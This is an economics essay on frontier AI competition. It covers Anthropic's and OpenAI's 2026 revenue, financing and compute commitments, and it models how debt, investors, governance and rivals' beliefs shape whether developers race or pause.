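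Small leads are valuable too. In the study's model, a developer with 27 percent of the market would reach 46 percent if it moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead, which is about three and a half months of progress. If it fell equally far behind, it would drop to 14 percent. The gain from moving ahead is larger than the loss from falling behind, so developers have good reason to try to overtake each other instead of keeping level.

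Does this lead them to spend too much? A developer that improves its model takes profit from its rivals, which is a reason to expect too much investment. It also gives customers benefits that it can't fully charge for, which is a reason to expect too little. With 27 percent of the market for each large developer and 19 percent for the outside models, standard pricing assumptions make the ratio of the first effect to the second

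(1 − 0.19 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) = 0.74.

A planner who counted everyone's profits and customers' gains would value a small improvement 17 percent more than the developer does, so investment is too low. The researchers could not precisely estimate how sensitive customers are to price, but the planner valued the improvement more than the developer did across all their estimates.

This calculation assumes that rivals do not react. To allow for reactions, Zhang and colleagues modelled two equal developers who decide each month whether to release a new version. If a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four versions a year. A cartel would have each release three, and the planner would want between six and twelve. The planner also wants more releases than the developers make when a release costs 4 percent or more, but at costs of 1 to 3 percent the researchers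 found no equilibrium to compare. The result therefore holds when rivals react, at least at the costs where the model has an equilibrium.

That is in tension with the older finding that patent races can make research too fast. But the planner in this study counts only profits, customers' benefits and costs. If a faster race also makes a catastrophe more likely, investment could be too high even when customers would buy more of what it produces.

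### Revenue and capability in late 2026

Anthropic now has the most revenue of the companies that mainly sell AI models. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion over nine months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its annualised revenue, which extends recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

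OpenAI's figures come from less direct sources. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below target. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's.

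| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |

Anthropic therefore has about 62 percent of the two companies' combined annualised revenue. That figure excludes the rest of the market, including Google, whose AI revenue is hard to compare because it comes largely through search, advertising and cloud services.

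Higher revenue has not brought steady profits. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss in the third. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest reported quarter was $13.5 billion.

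Anthropic does not have a clear lead in capability. A November scoreboard in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the two companies' best models the same score. Both also have unreleased models that worry their staff, so scores for public models may not show who is closest to AGI.

Benchmark scores also don't measure some of what customers pay for. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 did well on benchmarks, but early testers complained that it was hard to work with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do on usability. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9 percent of spending by software developers, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage.

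Revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI has partly followed how well users received their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users disliking its models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. OpenAI's revenue then stalled in the fourth quarter. Insiders largely blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, although sales had stopped growing weeks before the model came out in mid-November. But Anthropic still grew by 47 percent in its slower quarter, and OpenAI's revenue did not collapse. Customers of the big developers seem to respond to model quality much as OpenRouter's customers do, but more slowly.

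The company in second place has also earned a lot. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic started 2025 with $1 billion in annualised revenue, far behind OpenAI, and reached about $65 billion by July 2026. OpenAI lost first place but tripled its revenue in the year to August. It now earns about 62 percent as much as Anthropic, so the gap is much smaller than in a race where the winner takes everything.

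### What wears a lead away

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge. Any company with enough computers can offer the same open model, and competition between hosts pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Zhang and colleagues found that developers who sold their own open models typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host.

Open models are also catching up. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's recent pace, that is a drop from about nine months to four and a half. In the study's model, if the gap narrowed by a similar amount again, the outside models' share would rise from 19 to 39 percent.

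So far, though, customers have not moved in that direction. The outside models' share fell after May 2025, as programming agents, which carry out long coding tasks on their own, concentrated their spending on a few frontier models. A model that is nearly as good may not be a close substitute when a small mistake can ruin hours of work. The share is an imperfect measure of open-weight competition, however, because it includes free versions of proprietary models and leaves out the larger open models, which the study tracks individually.

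The price of a given level of capability has fallen by about 71 percent a year because developers release new models that offer more for the money, though they seldom cut the price of an existing model. A developer can therefore lose its lead in cheap, routine tasks even if no rival reaches the frontier.

### What might preserve it

Distribution helps a developer keep customers even when its model is no longer the best. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users. When OpenAI changes the default model, users who do nothing move to the new one, so OpenAI can keep them as customers even as the old model loses all its traffic. Businesses may also sign contracts with one supplier and build their own software around its products. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) considers this kind of retention more dependable than consumers' habits.

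The rise in customer spending reported in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors before its stock market listing, is better evidence of growing demand than of customers being unable to leave. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to 虎嗅网. But 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charges based on use, so those customers could cut their spending by sending work elsewhere.

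User data could also preserve a lead. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) describes an "AI flywheel", in which more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. So far this effect has not been strong enough to keep OpenAI ahead in revenue. Anthropic overtook it despite OpenAI's huge head start in users.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter far more. A developer with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, so being ahead would help it stay ahead. Suppose a lead would otherwise shrink by 0.6 log points a year. If better AI adds 0.3 log points a year, the lead still halves in a little over two years. If it adds 1.2, the lead doubles in about 14 months. The leads in the OpenRouter study were shrinking despite any help AI was already giving researchers, so growing leads had not become the normal pattern by October 2026.

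Anthropic expects AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that this is the company's central plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this would have a reason to compete for even a small lead, though today's customers will soon forget it.

### From present sales to the AGI payoff

AI developers' current sales are tiny compared with the payoff they hope for. Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of about $131 billion a year at current rates, roughly 0.1 percent of the $120 trillion world economy. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic is betting that AI will transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

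Supporters of that bet can point to revenue growth. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026. OpenAI responded to news of its flat sales by saying that the technology's economic potential was still at a very early stage. But extrapolating from past growth is risky, even over a year or two. Anthropic itself warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

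Anthropic's share price could make sense even if investors don't expect it to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, though Gruber argues otherwise. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about 19 times annualised revenue. If revenue quadrupled and a quarter of it became profit, they would have paid about 19 times profit, which is not extraordinary for a successful company. Some investors surely hope for AGI, but the share price also reflects expectations of ordinary growth, and we can't tell from the price how much is due to each.

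No market has priced AGI, and customers' past behaviour is a poor guide to the value of a system that could replace most workers or design its own successors. Developers have to rely on their own beliefs about that value, and small differences in those beliefs can matter more than all the sales data. If AGI were worth $10 trillion to the winner and nothing to anyone else, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion, more than three times the current gap in annual revenue between Anthropic and OpenAI. If the runner-up earned 62 percent as much as the winner, as OpenAI does today relative to Anthropic, the same percentage point would be worth $38 billion.

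## How funding enables competition and creates pressure to continue

A developer spends either what it wants to spend on competing or what it can raise, whichever is smaller, so more funding makes it compete harder only if it wants to spend more than it can raise. In the four-developer contest above, each developer wanted to spend $75 billion. A developer that could raise only $30 billion would spend all of it, plus any further funding investors offered, until it reached $75 billion. A developer that could already raise $100 billion would still spend $75 billion if investors offered more.

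A shortage of money at one developer can make its rivals compete harder or less hard, depending on how many there are. If the poorest of the four can spend only 30 billion, each of the others spends about 84 billion instead of 75, because each dollar is now a larger share of a smaller total. Total spending falls only from 300 to 281 billion. With just two developers, each would like to spend 100 billion, but if one has only 30 billion, the other spends about 80, which is enough to stay well ahead.

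### What frontier development costs

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Stan's (2026) *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Close to half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic's costs are rising quickly. Accounts summarised in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply operating costs of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.5 billion in the third quarter alone. Most of Anthropic's computing spending goes towards future models. In the first half of the year, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A developer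 that stopped trying to build more advanced models could in principle save most of its computing bill.

Google and Meta pay for AI out of profits from their other businesses. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a company with a large cloud business can also reserve scarce processors for itself and spread their cost over many services. An AI team inside such a company doesn't have to win over new investors every year, but it has to convince its parent company, which has other uses for the money. OpenAI, by contrast, had to cover a shortfall of about $21 billion in 2025. A developer with a rich parent company can keep going through a slump and could also slow down in a boom without running out of cash.

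Anthropic used to be in OpenAI's position but may be leaving it. Mowshowitz calculates that by late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to cover almost twice the computing bills due over the following year, even with no revenue. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. Its willingness to pay more to get computers immediately suggests that it is short of computers rather than money.

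### Borrowing against future revenue

Developers can also use computers they could not have bought outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance a building programme Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

In the larger of two arrangements, investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The company is buying enough chips to draw more than a gigawatt of power. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from a sale of the chips. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

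Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports but demanded 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid last, which explains some of the difference. Broadcom's support therefore saves at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

In the other arrangement, five data centre projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites that a company called Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

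Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Lenders made many of their commitments before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, which supports this conclusion. But Broadcom and Google backed most of the debt, and the loans were made during a boom. Lenders might refuse a developer whose sales had stalled and that had no supplier willing to back its debt.

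### Valuations that assume growth

Investors who buy shares at a high price are counting on growth. PitchBook estimated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 percent left after the direct costs of serving customers. Its annualised revenue would have to grow by roughly 45 to 55 percent a year for four years from its October 2026 level. In November, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, the company would need about $535 billion to $700 billion in 2030, or growth of 60 to 70 percent a year.

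A high share price puts pressure on a company's managers only through people who can act on it, such as shareholders who can replace directors, investors whom the company will need again, and employees who might leave. The price alone doesn't force the company to do anything. Anthropic, for example, never has to repay the money it raised by selling shares, and if the company disappoints, the buyers bear the loss.

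### Computing contracts

Suppliers can demand payment under their contracts whatever the shareholders think. On November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and extending to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the first 12 months, equal to 87 percent of its current annualised revenue. About half the total is due before the end of 2030.

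At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, much less than its own commitments. To meet those commitments, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

These contracts also make it less attractive to stop. Suppose a developer rents computers for 30 billion a year and uses two thirds of them to train its next model. If it can cancel, pausing training for a year saves 20 billion, which would offset some of the business it loses to rivals. If it has to pay anyway, the pause saves nothing. The developer could still use the idle computers to serve customers or do safety research, so the contracts push it to find revenue, not to build AGI. But when customers move to better models within months, it is hard to keep earning revenue without working towards AGI.

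The headline totals overstate how firmly developers are committed to spending. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion in total. But according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. It owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. However, it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so its payments are delayed if a data centre is late.

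### The next funding round

A developer that spends more than it earns has to go back to investors before its cash runs out. If it has $30 billion and loses $20 billion a year, it can last 18 months. A six-month delay for safety work would use up a third of that time with no new product to show investors. A profitable developer could take the same six months without raising money.

OpenAI is much closer to the first case. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion in its latest round by early November. Its operating loss in its latest reported quarter exceeded that amount.

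Needing investors can speed a developer up or slow it down. In a boom, investors may reward rapid growth and forgive large losses. When they start to worry about losses, they may refuse to fund the next expansion.

### Staff paid in shares

AI developers pay many of their employees partly in shares. These shares have risen so fast that philanthropies are preparing for a wave of donations from employees, according to Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. When the price falls, employees lose part of their pay and rivals' job offers look better, so managers have a reason to keep the price up even if shareholders can't remove them. But employees who have already sold enough shares can afford to object to the company's actions or quit.

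Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each and have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. At the flotation price of $83 a share, each holding was worth about $20 billion, of which the founder would keep $4 billion. The pledge makes the founders' own wealth less dependent on the share price, but they still have reason to care about it, because a 10 percent fall would cost each founder $400 million and the causes they want to support another $1.6 billion.

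### Why debt rewards gambling

Debt can tempt a company to take risks that destroy value. Suppose a company can choose between a safe plan that is certain to make it worth 100 and a gamble with an even chance of making it worth 180 or nothing. The gamble is worth only 90 on average, so a company without debt does better with the safe plan.

If the company owes 80, the safe plan leaves its owners 20. The gamble leaves them 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of 50. The owners therefore gain 30 on average by gambling, while the lenders' average repayment falls from 80 to 40.

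| Debt | Owners' payoff from the safe plan | Owners' average payoff from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 160 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, the owners prefer the gamble whenever the debt is above 20. Lenders can foresee this, but they can't solve the problem by charging more. A lender who advances 80 and expects an even chance of getting nothing back must be promised 160 to break even. But with a debt of 160, the safe plan leaves the owners with nothing, so they are certain to gamble.

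Lenders ask for collateral, restrict what the borrower can do, or find someone to guarantee the debt. Broadcom and Google have provided such guarantees for Anthropic's computers and data centres. Because the guarantees protect the lenders, the lenders have less reason to watch how Anthropic behaves.

Anthropic's shares are worth so much that its owners would lose heavily if a gamble failed, so the company's debts probably give them little reason to gamble today. Owners have more reason to gamble as their company's value falls towards what it owes. A crash in AI shares could therefore leave developers with less money to compete with, while giving the most indebted ones a reason to be more reckless with what they have left.

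Even a company with no debt has a similar temptation to risk a catastrophe, because its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, other people bear at least 85 percent of it. Insurance might not cover their losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company with large profits from other businesses has more to lose than a start-up, so it has more reason to be careful.

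### Investors who own stakes in rivals

Google competes with Anthropic, but also owns part of it and sells it computing power. In theory, owning part of a rival makes a developer compete less, because it gets something even if the rival wins, but a small stake has little effect. Suppose two developers compete for 400 billion and the first owns 10 percent of the second. If the first loses, its stake is still worth 40 billion, so winning is worth only 360 billion more than losing. In the simple contest, it then spends about 90 billion instead of 100, while its rival still spends almost 100.

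Google and Amazon also have good reasons to want Anthropic to spend more. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon. According to the investment blog inter.capital, Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic alongside Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computers.

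Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) finds several of the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a *Fortune* report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up the value of their Anthropic shares. These investors help pay for the race, and they profit from its growth through both their sales to Anthropic and their shares in it.

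An ordinary investment fund with shares in Google, Microsoft and Anthropic has a stronger reason to want restraint, since it pays for all sides of the competition. But many such funds also own shares in Nvidia, which earns its revenue from that spending.

### Governance meant to resist shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty gives directors a legal defence if they sacrifice profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to do so in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

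The voting rules protect managers more directly. One special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, no matter how many of their ordinary shares they give away. Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no vote. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board.

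Before the IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public benefit status. If so, protection from shareholders makes it more expensive to raise capital. Any such discount did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum.

These rules let the founders slow down but give them no reason to. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust is better at protecting good governance than AI safety. Many of the people who can overrule it have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares. Voting rules also don't reduce pressure from suppliers, who can demand payment without a seat on the board.

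Anthropic has shown that it will give up some revenue. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't base every decision on short-term profit, but the company did not slow its development.

Anthropic's original safety policy implied that it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company loosened this commitment several times, and that its valuation was higher each time. After a revision in October 2024 replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, the ratings group SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

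The timing doesn't prove that investors were responsible. Anthropic's valuation had been climbing for years, so almost any change to the policy would have followed an increase. The original policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers refused to match them, which suggests Anthropic was worried about rivals from the start.

A better test may come soon. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules are expensive, Anthropic will have to choose between following and changing them, now under the scrutiny of public shareholders.

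OpenAI's experience shows that employees can overturn a board's decision even when investors have no vote. Its nonprofit board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. They may also have liked Altman or distrusted the board, so the episode doesn't show how much the money mattered.

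### Did spending change when capital became dearer?

AI stocks fell in autumn 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors worried about how AI companies would finance their plans and whether the spending would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

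OpenAI had begun looking for money before the worst of the fall. In September, investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). It then lowered its target and still struggled to fill the round. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy client had shown interest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). OpenAI has also delayed its expected IPO to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

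Anthropic went public on November 19, two weeks after the market fell sharply. Its valuation was lower than the $2 trillion people first expected, but it found buyers easily.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation first expected or sought | $2 trillion | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| Valuation in the autumn deal | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Money raised by early December | more than $100 billion | about $11 billion of up to $20 billion |
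| Stock market listing | November 2026 | expected in the first half of 2027 |

OpenAI's difficulty raising money was partly a dispute about its valuation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion means selling 1.6 percent of the company. At half that valuation, it would mean selling 3.2 percent, which hardly seems ruinous for a developer that believes it is close to AGI. But a much lower valuation would upset existing investors and reduce the value of employees' shares. OpenAI may have been able to raise the money at a lower valuation and still had good reasons not to.

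By early December, OpenAI had changed how much it would raise, at what price and when it would list, but it had not publicly scaled back its computing plans to a comparable degree. Anthropic's reported obligations rose from $895.4 billion on November 2 to $900.9 billion on November 10. Because companies negotiate such contracts well in advance, an increase of this size in the week of the sell-off is weak evidence of how Anthropic responded to it.

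Capital did not really become scarce for Anthropic. It went public at a valuation well above the $965 billion that PitchBook had analysed earlier in the year, and its shares had risen about another 45 percent by December 4, according to *Fortune*. OpenAI found money harder to raise, but only for a few months, and its weak sales gave investors a separate reason to hesitate. The autumn's events therefore show that a developer can keep its spending plans through a brief funding squeeze, but not what would happen in a long one.

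The telecommunications crash illustrates this better. Marciniak cites figures showing that capital spending by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed. But demand for the internet kept growing, and later companies used the networks that the failed ones had built.

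Much of today's AI investment comes from companies with large profits, which makes a collapse on that scale less likely. Those companies could also keep building if outside investors withdrew, while OpenAI would have to find new revenue, cut its spending or accept a buyer. AI chips become outdated much faster than fibre-optic cables, so a developer could not wait a few years and resume with the same equipment. A long shortage of capital would probably leave only the developers that had never depended on outside investors.

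## Beliefs about whether rivals will race

A developer that can afford to race still has to decide whether it should. The answer may depend on what its rivals do, which it usually doesn't know when it has to decide. Two developers with the same budget and the same prize for winning can therefore behave very differently if one expects its rivals to hold back and the other doesn't.

### The belief at which racing pays

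Suppose two developers each choose between racing and restraint. These are one developer's payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 8 | 3 |

Two developers both do best when neither races, perhaps because this gives them time to make their AI safe. A developer that races alone wins more customers, but the added risk outweighs that gain. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets nothing.

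Let a be what a developer gains by racing if its rival holds back, and b what it gains by racing if its rival races. Here a is 8 − 10 = −2 and b is 3 − 0 = 3. If p is the probability that the rival races, the developer's expected gain from racing is

pb + (1 − p)a,

and it should race if this is positive. With these numbers the gain is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which is positive when p is more than 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both choices pay 6 on average.

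A developer that sees a 35 percent chance of its rival racing should hold back, and one that sees a 45 percent chance should race, even if they have the same money and the same prize. The payoffs determine the threshold. If the payoff from racing alone were 9.5 instead of 8, a would be −0.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.5/3.5, or about 14 percent. A developer that put the chance at 20 percent would then race instead of holding back, while one that put it at 45 percent would race in either case.

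Holding back takes more trust when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer has three rivals who decide independently, and a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of restraint for everyone else. If each rival has a 16 percent chance of racing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41 percent, which is above the threshold at which the developer should race. With only one rival, the chance would be 16 percent, well below the threshold.

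### When beliefs make no difference, or work in reverse

Beliefs matter only if a and b have opposite signs. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 12 instead of 8. Then a is 2 and b is 3, so each developer does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Both end up with 3, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the rival wouldn't prevent the race, because a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain 2 by racing. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would prevent it by making both a and b negative.

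The original payoffs make a coordination game. In one equilibrium both developers race, and in another both hold back. Reassurance can work in this game because a developer that comes to trust its rival to hold back no longer wants to race.

A developer can also have less reason to race when its rival is more likely to race, as in the game of chicken. Suppose two racers would make a catastrophe far more likely than one would, so that each gets 0 if both race, while a developer that holds back against a racer still gets 4. If a developer that races alone gets 12, then a is 2 and b is −4, and the developer should race only if p is below a third.

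| Racing alone | Restraint against a racer | Mutual racing | a | b | The developer should race if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 | p is above 0.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | always |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | p is below 0.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | −4 | never |

(Mutual restraint pays 10 in every row.)

In chicken, a developer gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, for example by signing computing contracts that it can't cancel. In the coordination game, the same contracts would provoke the rival into racing too. So an outsider can't tell whether an enormous new data centre will deter rivals or lead them to race without knowing something about the rivals' payoffs.

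*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two chief executives who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

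Developers who prefer a joint pause to a race could be in either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also prefer mutual restraint (a payoff of 10) to mutual racing (a payoff of 3), but each would break the pause if it could. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of a coordination game, because he was asked what he would do if he knew that the others would stop. But advocating a pause is much easier than keeping to one, so his answer may not predict what he would do.

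Even in a coordination game, two developers who both want restraint can end up racing. Each will race if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to, and each knows the other is making the same calculation. A developer that believes in its rival's good intentions may still expect the rival to race out of fear, so to hold back, it also has to believe that the rival trusts it.

### Pacing development to match safety

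The developers in these examples choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed, as can the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026.

Safety research also advances, at a constant fraction g of the firms' full speed. It raises a safety threshold, the level of capability that firms can reach without danger. While the more capable firm is above this threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so a follower can't reduce it by slowing down.

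A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. In an invented example, α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed, so g is 0.5.

If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety research, each loses 0.3 a year of growth from its own progress. But its rival's slower progress also does it less harm, which is worth 0.2 a year. The net cost is 0.1. A firm that slows down alone bears the full cost of 0.3. These two costs are the cutoffs in the model:

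(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 and (1 − g)α = 0.3.

If the hazard is below 0.1 a year, the firms race, because even if both paced, they would lose more from slower growth than they would gain from lower risk. Racing is therefore better for both firms, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The model counts only the firms' profits, however, so racing may leave everyone else worse off.

If the hazard is above 0.3, a leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing, at least until the rival caught up. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

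Between 0.1 and 0.3, racing and pacing are both equilibria. A firm gains by slowing down if its rival does the same, but loses if its rival keeps racing. The payoffs are the same in both equilibria, so which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Firms can be worth much more if they pace than if they race. Profits that grow at a steady rate are worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate) times their current annual level. Suppose firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.25 a year. If they pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.1, so each firm is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.7 times its annual profit. If they race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2, but the hazard effectively adds to the discount rate. With a hazard of 0.2, or about an 18 percent chance of disaster in a year, each firm is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + 0.2), or 4 times its annual profit.

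| Hazard above the safety threshold (per year) | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibrium strategies | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10 | racing | none |
| 0.12 | 6.7 | 5.9 | both | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 4 | both | 3.6 years |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 2.2 | pacing | any |

The hazard in this example is constant, however far the leader is above the threshold. The model also allows the hazard to rise with that distance. The cutoffs then apply to the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as the rising hazard does.

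If one firm is ahead, pacing may require it to give up its lead by slowing down while the other catches up at full speed. Both firms then advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader accepts this if it values the added safety more than its lead.

Firms can also reach a point where pausing is no longer worthwhile. AI already above the threshold keeps creating risk during a pause until safety research catches up. With a hazard of 0.2, two equally advanced firms would pause only if they were no more than about a year of full-speed development ahead of safety, which means a pause of up to about two years. If they were further ahead, they would prefer to keep racing, because pausing would sacrifice growth and still leave them facing most of the danger.

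Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms give up less speed when they slow down to match its pace. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.3 to 0.12.

In the model, both firms know the hazard, but in reality nobody does, and disagreement about it can create distrust. A developer that puts the hazard at 0.05 has no reason to keep a promise to slow down. A rival that puts it at 0.2 would like to slow down, but may race because it expects the first developer to break its promise.

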